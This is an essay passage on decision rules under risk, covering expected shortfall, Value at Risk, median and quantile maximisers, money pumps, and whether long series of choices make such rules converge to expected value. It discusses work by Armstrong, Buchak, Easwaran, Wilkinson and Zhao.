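An agent can use expected shortfall as a decision rule by choosing the lottery with the best average over its worst outcomes. If the agent looks at the worst share α, the value of a lottery with quantile function Q is

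(1/α) × ∫ Q(t) dt from 0 to α.

Expected shortfall equals the expected value when α is 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α shrinks towards 0. For the rescue plan with α = 0.25, the worst quarter consists of a 0.20 chance of saving nobody and a 0.05 chance of saving 16 people, so the average is 3.2 lives. Expected shortfall is also a rank-dependent rule, with a risk function that is 0 up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

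Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for a good measure of risk:

- Combining two positions should never produce more risk than the sum of their separate risks.
- Multiplying a position by a positive number should multiply its risk by the same number.
- A position that never does worse than another should not have a higher risk.
- Adding a sure amount of money should lower the risk by that amount.

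Value at Risk can violate the condition about combining positions. Suppose a bank can make loans that each have a 3% chance of defaulting, and that it loses the whole amount of any loan that defaults. Defaults are independent, and we can ignore interest.

| Loans | Value at Risk, 5% level | Expected shortfall, 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 60 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 120 |
| Two loans of 100 | 100 | 101.8 |

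With two loans, the chance of at least one default is 5.9%, just above the 5% level. Lending everything to one borrower is therefore safer, as measured by Value at Risk, than dividing it between two. Splitting the loan reduces the chance of losing all 200 from 3% to 0.09%, but Value at Risk does not reflect this.

In a talk called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the same title as a paper he co-wrote, Heath objected that Value at Risk can discourage diversification. He added that a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. In the example, two departments could each make one loan and report a risk of 0, but the bank's overall risk would be 100.

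Expected shortfall avoids this problem. Over the worst 5% of outcomes for the two loans together, the average loss on either loan cannot exceed its average over its own worst 5%. Their combined expected shortfall therefore cannot exceed the sum of their separate expected shortfalls.

A similar argument works for r(p) = p² if utility is proportional to money. Suppose the bank tries both loans twice. The worse of the two combined results is at least as good as the sum of each loan's worse result, because the loans may not do badly on the same try. In general, a rank-dependent rule of this kind rewards diversification if r is convex, but a staircase with several steps is not convex.

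Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than Value at Risk. Suppose a bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing 1,000, and otherwise breaks even. At the 1% level, its expected shortfall is 100. But if the bank estimates this from 250 days of records, there is a 78% chance that the records contain no loss and the estimate is 0. If they contain one loss, the estimate is 400. The true Value at Risk at the same level is 0, and its estimate will almost always be 0 too.

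Errors in the records have a similar effect. Adding three zeros to the largest recorded loss can change the estimated expected shortfall enormously without changing the estimated Value at Risk. A quantile does not depend on the size of the extreme losses, so it is easy to estimate but does not reflect the danger they pose.

### Vast gains and vast losses

The table applies these rules to a one-in-a-million chance of gaining or losing a billion, with no change otherwise. Utility equals value, and a negative number means the agent would pay to avoid the lottery.

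| Rule | Chance of gaining a billion | Chance of losing a billion | Effect of raising the stakes without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 | −1,000 | Both values grow without limit |
| Median | 0 | 0 | None |
| M_100 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 0.001 | about −2,000 | Both values grow without limit |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0 | −100,000 | Only the loss grows without limit |

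An agent that maximises the average of its worst 1% of outcomes is safe from Bostrom's mugger, because a promise so unlikely to be kept can't improve those outcomes. It would also wear a seat belt if death were more than about 1,000 times as bad as the nuisance. But it would turn down a 1 dollar ticket with a 98% chance of paying a million dollars, because it would lose the dollar in all of the worst 1% of outcomes.

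An agent that judges bets by expected shortfall, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, is also more vulnerable than an expected value maximiser to Yudkowsky's original mugger, who makes a threat. If the agent thinks the threat has a 10^-16 chance of being genuine, the threat gets a weight of 10^-14 in that average. Rules that stress bad outcomes can therefore make extravagant threats more effective, even though they can protect an agent from extravagant promises.

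### Unbounded weights

The weights in Buchak's formula run from 0 to 1. Easwaran shows that using any other finite range leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but that an infinite range allows new kinds of preference. An example is r(p) = −log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1 and so gives infinite weight to the worst outcome. An agent with this function always prefers the lottery whose worst outcome is better. If the worst outcomes are equally good, they cancel out, and the agent compares the rest using finite weights.

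For example, suppose an agent chooses between an even chance of 2 or 0 and equal chances of 2, x and 0. The worst outcome is 0 in both cases. An agent who maximises expected utility is indifferent when x is 1, and an agent with r(p) = −log(1 − p) is indifferent when x is about 0.83. An agent with r(p) = tan(πp/2), another function that gives infinite weight to the worst outcome, is indifferent when x is about 0.73. All these agents value an improvement in any outcome, whereas a maximin agent would be indifferent whatever x was.

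Easwaran can also put the infinite weight at the median, by using r(p) = tan(πp), which rises to infinity as p approaches one half and then restarts from minus infinity. The agent compares medians first and considers the other outcomes only if the medians are equal. It can therefore refuse every finite promise from Bostrom's mugger, because giving up the wallet lowers the median, and still count every improvement when the medians are equal. Ordinary weights could not do both. Unlike a median maximiser, this agent would rather face a 49% chance of a light injury than the same chance of death. But it would still refuse to wear a slightly uncomfortable seat belt on a single trip, because the discomfort lowers the median.

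With r(p) = tan(3πp), the weight is infinite at three points: one sixth, one half and five sixths of the way down from the best outcome. These preferences use several quantiles, as M_n does, but the agent can't trade one quantile off against another. The rescue plan saves 100, 16 and 0 people at the three points. This is better than saving 30 people for certain at the first point and worse at the other two, so the agent cannot rank the two options. M_n avoids this problem by averaging the quantiles. Easwaran says it is not obvious what this kind of function would be useful for.

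Infinite weights also violate two of Buchak's axioms, which exist to rule them out. An agent who puts infinite weight on the worst outcome will reject any activity that adds even the smallest chance of a worse one.

Easwaran's method of comparing lotteries in pairs is useful even for agents with ordinary weights, because it can rank some lotteries that have no mean. It adapts a proposal by the philosopher Mark Colyvan. Instead of giving each lottery a number, the agent subtracts the quantiles of one from those of the other and averages the differences:

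∫ [Q_X(t) − Q_Y(t)] dt from 0 to 1.

If X is the Cauchy lottery with an extra dollar and Y is the ordinary Cauchy lottery, every difference is 1 dollar, so the agent prefers X. M_n gives the same ranking. But if X is the ordinary Cauchy lottery and Y is a sure 0 dollars, the integral is undefined, so Easwaran's method leaves the two unranked, whereas M_n values both at 0 and ranks them as equally good.

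## One choice at a time, or one policy for a lifetime

An agent can apply a decision rule to each choice as it comes, or to a plan that covers all its choices. For someone who maximises expected utility, the two methods agree, because the best plan consists of the choices that will look best when the time comes. The two methods can give different answers for agents who violate the independence axiom, including those who maximise a median, a mean of quantiles or risk-weighted utility. Houshalter and Armstrong knew this in 2015, and both recommended applying the rule to the whole plan.

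### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose an agent maximises M_20 and can either receive 4 dollars for certain or take a 6% chance of 100 dollars. One of the gamble's 19 quantiles is 100 dollars and the other 18 are 0, so its M_20 is 100/19, or about 5.26 dollars, and the agent gambles.

Now suppose the choice will arise only if a fair coin lands heads. On tails, the agent gets nothing.

| Choice on heads | M_20 before the toss | M_20 after heads |
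|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars for certain | 1.89 | 4 |
| 6% chance of 100 dollars | 0 | 5.26 |

Before the toss, planning to gamble gives a 3% chance of the prize, which is below the cut-off of 1/20. Planning to take the 4 dollars gives a 50% chance of getting them, so nine of the 19 quantiles are 4. The agent plans to take the 4 dollars, but if the coin lands heads, it abandons the plan and gambles.

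A trader can profit from this. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for the gamble that is valid only on heads. Before the toss, the trader charges 1 dollar to exchange it for a ticket that pays 4 dollars on heads. The agent accepts, because 1.89 − 1 is more than 0. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another dollar, and the agent accepts again, because 5.26 − 1 is more than 4. It now has its original ticket and is 2 dollars poorer. If the coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and the agent is 1 dollar poorer. Either way, it would have done better by refusing to trade.

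This is a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about exploitation. Money pumps are a separate argument for accepting the theorem's axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds them compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

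### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

The agent that accepted both trades was myopic. It followed whichever plan looked best at the time, without foreseeing that it would change its mind.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. If both options will be available after heads, it knows that it will gamble, so its position is worth 0 before the toss. It would pay up to 1.89 dollars in advance to have the gamble removed, even though it could get the same even chance of 4 dollars for free by not gambling.

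A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the outset and keeps to it. It takes the 4 dollars and pays nobody.

Zhao describes an argument by Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in 1990. McClennen listed three things we might want from an agent that makes a series of choices, and argued that no method provides them all:

- The agent keeps the same plan throughout. Myopic agents fail to do this.
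- It follows the plan it would have picked if one initial choice had settled everything. Sophisticated agents fail to do this.
- It can ignore the past at each decision. Resolute agents cannot.

McClennen thought that the freedom to ignore the past was the best of the three to give up. The M_20 example shows a drawback of giving it up. Let q be the probability, at the outset, that the choice would arise. The best plan is to gamble if q is above 5/6 and to take the 4 dollars if q is between 1/20 and 5/6. Two resolute agents facing the same options may therefore have to choose differently because one was less likely to face them. If q is 1/20 or less, both plans have an M_20 of 0, so the rule does not rank them. Most of the particular choices in a life seemed far less likely than that at the beginning, so the agent can evaluate them only together with many others.

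### A single policy for life

Armstrong proposed that an agent make a single "ultra-choice", in which it lists every policy it could follow, calculates the median result of each, and picks the policy with the highest median. He argued that independence does not apply to an agent that chooses only once. In reply to a commenter, he confirmed that the agent would choose its policy using its initial probabilities and never choose again in light of what it learned.

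One commenter argued that an agent can pay for nothing even if it makes only one choice in its life. In an example using the lotteries above, the agent has a 1/3 chance of choosing outright between 4 dollars and the 6% chance of 100 dollars. It has a 2/3 chance of facing the same choice but receiving what it chose only if a coin lands heads. If the agent applies M_20 after learning which situation it is in, it will gamble in the outright choice and take the 4 dollars in the other, and it will pay a small fee to do so in either case. Overall, it has a 1/3 chance of the 4 dollars, a 1/3 chance of the gamble and a 1/3 chance of nothing. It could have had the same chances for free by making the opposite choice in each situation.

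This objection succeeds against an agent that starts deliberating after it knows its situation. An agent that chooses a policy beforehand would see that the two policies give identical chances, and would not pay. It would instead take the 4 dollars in both situations, a policy with an M_20 of about 2.74. Armstrong and Houshalter can therefore answer the objection, but only if the policy also covers situations that the agent already knows it is not in. Someone who adopts M_20 at age 40 must either work out which policy would have been best from birth or start from today, and the two methods may lead to different choices.

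### Finding the policy with the highest median

Planning algorithms usually work backwards from the last decision, and at each step they use only the expected reward still to come. That is not enough to maximise a quantile of the total reward over a finite series of decisions, because the best choice also depends on the reward already earned. Instead, the algorithm can fix a target for the total and find the policy most likely to reach it. This is an expected utility problem, with a utility of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for falling short, so the algorithm can work backwards as usual if it keeps track of the reward so far. It then repeats the calculation for other targets. The highest available median is the highest target that some policy has more than an even chance of reaching. For Q(τ), the chance must be more than 1 − τ. M_n is harder to maximise because it averages several quantiles,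 so there is no single target.

For example, suppose an agent can play or skip each of 100 fair bets that win or lose 1 dollar. To reach 6 dollars, it should bet until it is 6 dollars ahead and then stop, which works with probability 0.55. The best chance of reaching 7 dollars is 0.48. The highest median is therefore 6 dollars, although every policy has an expected total of zero. If the agent falls too far behind to reach 6 dollars, its remaining choices don't affect the median.

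A commenter on Armstrong's post described the same problem over a whole lifetime. Suppose an agent lets itself die after any injury bad enough to put it in the bottom half of outcomes. This policy has the same median outcome as seeking treatment. So planning over a lifetime does not remove the problem, and someone who has bad luck early could spend decades in the bottom half.

Armstrong also remarked that a policy with the highest median almost certainly maximises the expectation of some utility function. One such function depends only on whether the agent reaches a target total, so a resolute median maximiser behaves like an orthodox agent that cares only about reaching that target. It sets the target at the start by working out what total it has an even chance of achieving.

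### The 2026 case against independence

In 2026 the LessWrong writer Ihor defended resolute choice at length in *On The Independence Axiom*. He began with Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and considers only what is still possible at each decision. Ihor replied that carrying out one's plans is enough to defeat a money pump, so an agent can safely violate independence if it lets its choices depend on possibilities that are already gone.

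Ihor had also claimed that sophisticated agents are safe from money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that these agents sometimes pay for what they could have kept for free, and Ihor added a correction. Thornley then raised a dilemma from Gustafsson's book. When the time comes to act, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences to fit the plan, which doesn't defend its original preferences. Ihor answered that such an agent's preferences were always about the whole course of events, so they never change.

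This answer is consistent, since an agent that uses M_20 to rank whole plans can go on comparing 1.89 with 0 after the coin has landed heads. But then, because of what might have happened on tails, it gives up a gamble it would otherwise prefer. Another critic of the post called this leaving money on the table and pointed out that being money-pumped is bad for essentially the same reason, so it is odd to accept one and not the other.

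Ihor also quoted a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. LessWrong writers call an agent that still cares about them updateless. Caring about those worlds might justify a sacrifice on heads that helps somebody on tails. In the M_20 example, however, the result on tails is the same whatever the agent does on heads. If an updateless agent ranked plans by expected dollars, or by any expected utility, the tails outcome would make no difference to its choice on heads.

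Critics disputed two of the post's other examples. Ihor defended the common choices in the Allais paradox by arguing that a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk. One critic pointed out that people do the opposite, choosing the safer lottery when the shared outcome is a million. Ihor also claimed that Peters's agent, which maximises the growth rate of wealth, violates independence without being irrational. Another critic replied that an agent with logarithmic utility would make the same choices and satisfy the axiom. Ihor correctly answered that the two agents differ when bets add or subtract fixed amounts. An agent with 1,000 dollars and logarithmic utility would refuse an even chance of winning 600 or losing 500, but Peters's agent would accept it as one of a series of such bets.

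### What a long series does to the rules

Choosing a policy for life has another effect, which Armstrong saw as a point in its favour. If the agent faces many bets, its policy will be close to the one that maximises the expectation. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, had already proved a result of this kind. He replaced independence with two weaker assumptions:

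- If a lottery's standard deviation is small enough compared with its mean, the agent values it almost as highly as receiving the mean for certain.
- The agent never prefers a lottery to receiving its mean for certain.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse N independent lotteries, each with a mean of at least β and a standard deviation of at most K. If it accepts them all, the total has a mean of at least N × β and a standard deviation of at most K × √N. For large N, the spread is small compared with the mean, so the agent values the whole collection at nearly its mean. It must therefore accept lotteries that make up almost all of the total expected value, because refusing more than a small share would be worse than accepting them all.

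A median maximiser violates the second assumption, since it prefers a 51% chance of saving 31 people to saving 30 for certain. But the bound that Armstrong used in 2015, that a mean and a median never differ by more than the standard deviation, leads to a similar result. Let E* be the highest expected total that any policy offers, and let s* be the standard deviation under that policy. Let E and s be the mean and standard deviation under the policy with the highest median. Moving from mean to median and back costs at most one standard deviation each time, so

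E ≥ E* − s* − s.

If the N bets are independent, each has a standard deviation of at most K, and both policies fix all their choices in advance, then the median maximiser's expected total is at most 2K√N below the mean maximiser's. The difference per bet is at most 2K/√N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. This bound does not cover policies that respond to earlier results, because their totals can have a larger spread.

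The central limit theorem extends the argument to other quantiles. If each bet has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and N is large, the total has quantiles of about

Q(τ) = N × μ + z × σ × √N,

where z depends only on τ. It is 0 for the median and −1.64 for Q(0.05). A difference in μ eventually outweighs a difference in the other term, so agents that maximise any quantile strictly between the two extremes, or an average of several, come to agree with expected value.

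Armstrong illustrated this with a repeated deal in which the agent pays for a chance of winning 1 pound. If the price is 5 pence and the chance is 10%, the expected profit is 5 pence per deal. A median maximiser refuses a single deal, because it would probably lose its stake. If it can make 100 deals, it accepts 97, for a median profit of 5.15 pounds and an expected profit of 4.85 pounds, only 15 pence less than if it had accepted them all. A median maximiser would also accept Bostrom's mugging, but only if it could make about 7 quadrillion independent deals of that kind.

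The seat belt was a harder case, because 40,000 car trips without one carry only a 33% chance of death. Armstrong responded by including every other small risk. Suppose a person faces 300,000 risks in a lifetime, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death that a trivial precaution would remove. Taking no precautions would leave a 95% chance of dying from one of them. Someone who maximises the median, and considers death worse than any amount of inconvenience, skips about 69,000 precautions and takes the rest. This is close to what an expected utility maximiser would do, but it leaves almost a 50% chance of death.

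Armstrong then supposed that each risk is also ten times as likely to injure the person as to kill them, and that injuries too are worse than any inconvenience. The person now skips only about 6,300 precautions, and the chance of death falls to about 6%. A commenter replied that if some precautions prevent only deaths and others only injuries, the person will skip those against death first, because each prevents a tenth as many bad outcomes for the same inconvenience. The chance of death then goes back to almost 50%.

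Armstrong also suggested counting decisions that the agent can imagine but will never face. This would bring the median still closer to the mean, but the horizon would then depend on how many decisions the agent chose to imagine, and an agent that imagined enough independent muggings would pay the mugger.

Ihor objected that Armstrong's 2009 theorem covers only payoffs that add up, not wealth that multiplies. The objection is correct, but lives saved are a payoff that adds up.

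### Samuelson's colleague

Samuelson argued in 1963 that his colleague was inconsistent to refuse one bet with an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100 but accept a series of 100 such bets. If the colleague would refuse the bet however much he had already won or lost, he would refuse the hundredth bet when he came to it. For him, 100 bets are then no better than 99, 99 are no better than 98, and so on down to none.

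Wilkinson answers that this argument assumes the colleague's attitude to one more bet does not depend on his winnings so far. Among expected utility maximisers, that holds in general only for those with linear or exponential utility functions. With other utility functions, someone can refuse a single bet and accept a long series of them without inconsistency.

A median maximiser, by contrast, really would refuse one more bet at any level of wealth, because a single bet has a median of −100 dollars. Two bets have a median of 100 dollars, and 100 bets have a median of 5,000 dollars with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss. A resolute median maximiser therefore takes all 100, while a sophisticated one uses Samuelson's reasoning, working back from the last bet, and takes none.

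### How many choices are enough

The philosopher Johanna Thoma objected to Buchak's theory in 2019. According to Wilkinson, she argued that resolute agents with many choices ahead of them would behave almost exactly like expected value maximisers, so the theory offers no real alternative. Zhao makes a similar argument about moral decisions. Suppose one response to an epidemic has an even chance of saving 1,000 people or nobody, and another saves 400 for certain. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the safe one.

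Zhao's conditions can be met by a long series of different, independent choices, as long as no single one outweighs the rest and the agent is not "extraordinarily risk-averse". His example of an agent who is has utility −4^(−x) for x dollars and would rather lose 5 dollars for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10. But an exponential utility function need not be so extreme, and the capped utility function that protects an agent from Pascal's mugger is also exponential.

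Wilkinson proves general versions of these claims and tests them on his two charities, A (one person helped for certain) and B (a 1% chance of helping 101). Suppose an agent will face this choice N times. The table shows how large N must be, under each rule, for always choosing B to be better than always choosing A. The figures for square-root and logarithmic utility are Wilkinson's, and the others follow from the definitions of the rules.

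| What the agent maximises | Number of choices needed |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 |
| Median | 69, but with reversals until about 6,700 |
| M_100 | about 200 |
| Square-root utility | about 2,540 |
| Logarithmic utility, ln(v + 1) | about 5,060 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | about 321,000 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p⁴ | about 1.07 million |
| Q(0.05) | about 2.7 million |

Wilkinson's figure of 11 choices for r(p) = p² is a mistake. Eleven is the number of Bs needed to beat a single A. Under Buchak's formula, choosing B 11 times is worth about 1.1, while choosing A 11 times is worth 11. For large N, choosing B every time is worth about 1.01 × N − 5.67 × √N, which exceeds the value of choosing A every time, N, only after about 321,000 choices. His figure of 55 for r(p) = p⁴ is also far too low.

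The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case against Thoma. Someone who gives to charity every week for 60 years makes about 3,100 donations. With r(p) = p², which Buchak considers reasonable, this person would choose the surgery every time.

Judged by the median, the better option in this example keeps switching as the number of choices grows. Up to 68 choices, B probably never succeeds, so its median total is 0 and A is better. From 69 to 100 choices, the median number of successes is one, so B's median total is 101 and B is better. The two tie at 101 choices. A is better again from 102 to 167, and at 168 the median rises to two successes and B is better. The switching continues. A is better for the last time at 6,566 choices, and the last tie is at 6,666.

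These reversals appear only if the agent must make the same choice every time. With 150 choices, it can choose B 69 times and A 81 times. The median total is 101 + 81 = 182, compared with 150 for all As and 101 for all Bs. In any series of 69 or more choices, the best fixed plan contains fewer than 100 As, so the proportion of Bs approaches 1 as the series gets longer. A median maximiser who can mix the two options therefore moves towards maximising expected value much sooner than the agents with square-root, logarithmic or risk-weighted utility.

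### Exceptions to the theorems

Wilkinson's theorems about repeated choices apply when one option has a strictly higher expected value. An agent with risk-weighted utility will then prefer repeating that option to repeating the other, given enough repetitions, provided its risk function r is continuous. The risk functions of the median and M_n are discontinuous staircases, but the proof still covers them because it uses continuity only at probabilities of 0 and 1, where the staircases are flat.

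If two options have equal expected values, the agent may never become indifferent between them. Someone with a convex risk function prefers saving one person for certain to an even chance of saving two or none, however often the choice comes up.

For expected utility, Wilkinson requires the agent's absolute risk aversion (how averse it is to a bet of fixed size) to strictly increase or strictly decrease as the total grows. This excludes exponential utility, under which the total doesn't affect the agent's choices between bets. Zhao requires that utility not fall exponentially or faster as losses grow.

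Neither condition is strong enough, because the function u(v) = −ln(1 + e^(−v)) meets both, yet an agent with this utility function prefers A to B at every horizon. After N choices of A, the agent's utility is within about e^(−N) of its upper limit of 0. After N choices of B, the agent still has a 0.99^N chance of having helped nobody, which shrinks far more slowly than e^(−N). An agent with bounded utility can therefore remain cautious however many choices it faces.

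### Choices that come once, and choices near the end

Wilkinson also considers an agent that faces a choice only once but will face many other risky choices later. The uncertainty about those choices acts as background noise, so the agent again comes to prefer the option with the higher expected value. This can take an enormous number of later choices. Suppose r(p) = p², the agent must choose once between A and B, and each later choice gives an even chance of saving two people or none. The agent prefers B only if about 8 million of these later choices follow. If the stakes in the first choice are 1,000 times larger, about 8 trillion must follow.

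The argument also weakens towards the end of a series. If an old person and a young person face the same epidemic, Zhao's reasoning may require the young one to choose the risky response but allow the old one to choose the safe one. Zhao accepts this for someone who has few decisions left when they adopt a plan. For someone who adopted the plan long ago, he compares keeping to it with keeping a promise. He also argues that people can think of themselves as the same person over time only if they are willing to follow long-term plans.

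A sophisticated agent with r(p) = p² never chooses B over A, even in a long series. It will choose A at the last decision, and since A involves no risk, it faces the same choice one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Wilkinson replies that this depends on A being certain. If A succeeds only 90% of the time, later choices add some uncertainty, and a sophisticated agent chooses B at the beginning of a long enough series, though with r(p) = p² it must have roughly 740,000 choices left.

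Anyone who defends a quantile rule as a policy for life therefore faces a dilemma. If the agent has many independent bets of comparable size, the rule leads to almost the same policy as expected value, which is simpler. If the agent has few such bets, or if one choice outweighs the others, the rule has the same faults as in single decisions. A commenter raised the first problem with Armstrong, asking what the point of the median was if he defended it as an approximation of the mean. Armstrong replied that the median and mean still differ for extremely unlikely events and for distributions with no mean.

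Wilkinson also defends cautious rules more generally, arguing that people rarely repeat their most important choices. His examples include Harry Truman's decision about using nuclear weapons, Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill and Norman Borlaug's decision to breed new kinds of wheat. Two theories that agree about everyday choices can still disagree about these, and having the right theory matters most when the stakes are high. Similarly, utilitarianism agrees with Kant's ethics in most everyday cases, but that is no reason to reject it.

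This shows that a rule can differ from expected value in ways that matter, but not that the median is better where they differ. If the pill was the only thing at stake and success was less likely than not, someone in McCormick's position who maximised the median would have given nothing. If she had maximised M_100 instead, she would have funded the research as long as its chance of success was above 1% and the benefit was large enough. Wilkinson's reply therefore supports M_n and risk-weighted utility more than it supports the median.
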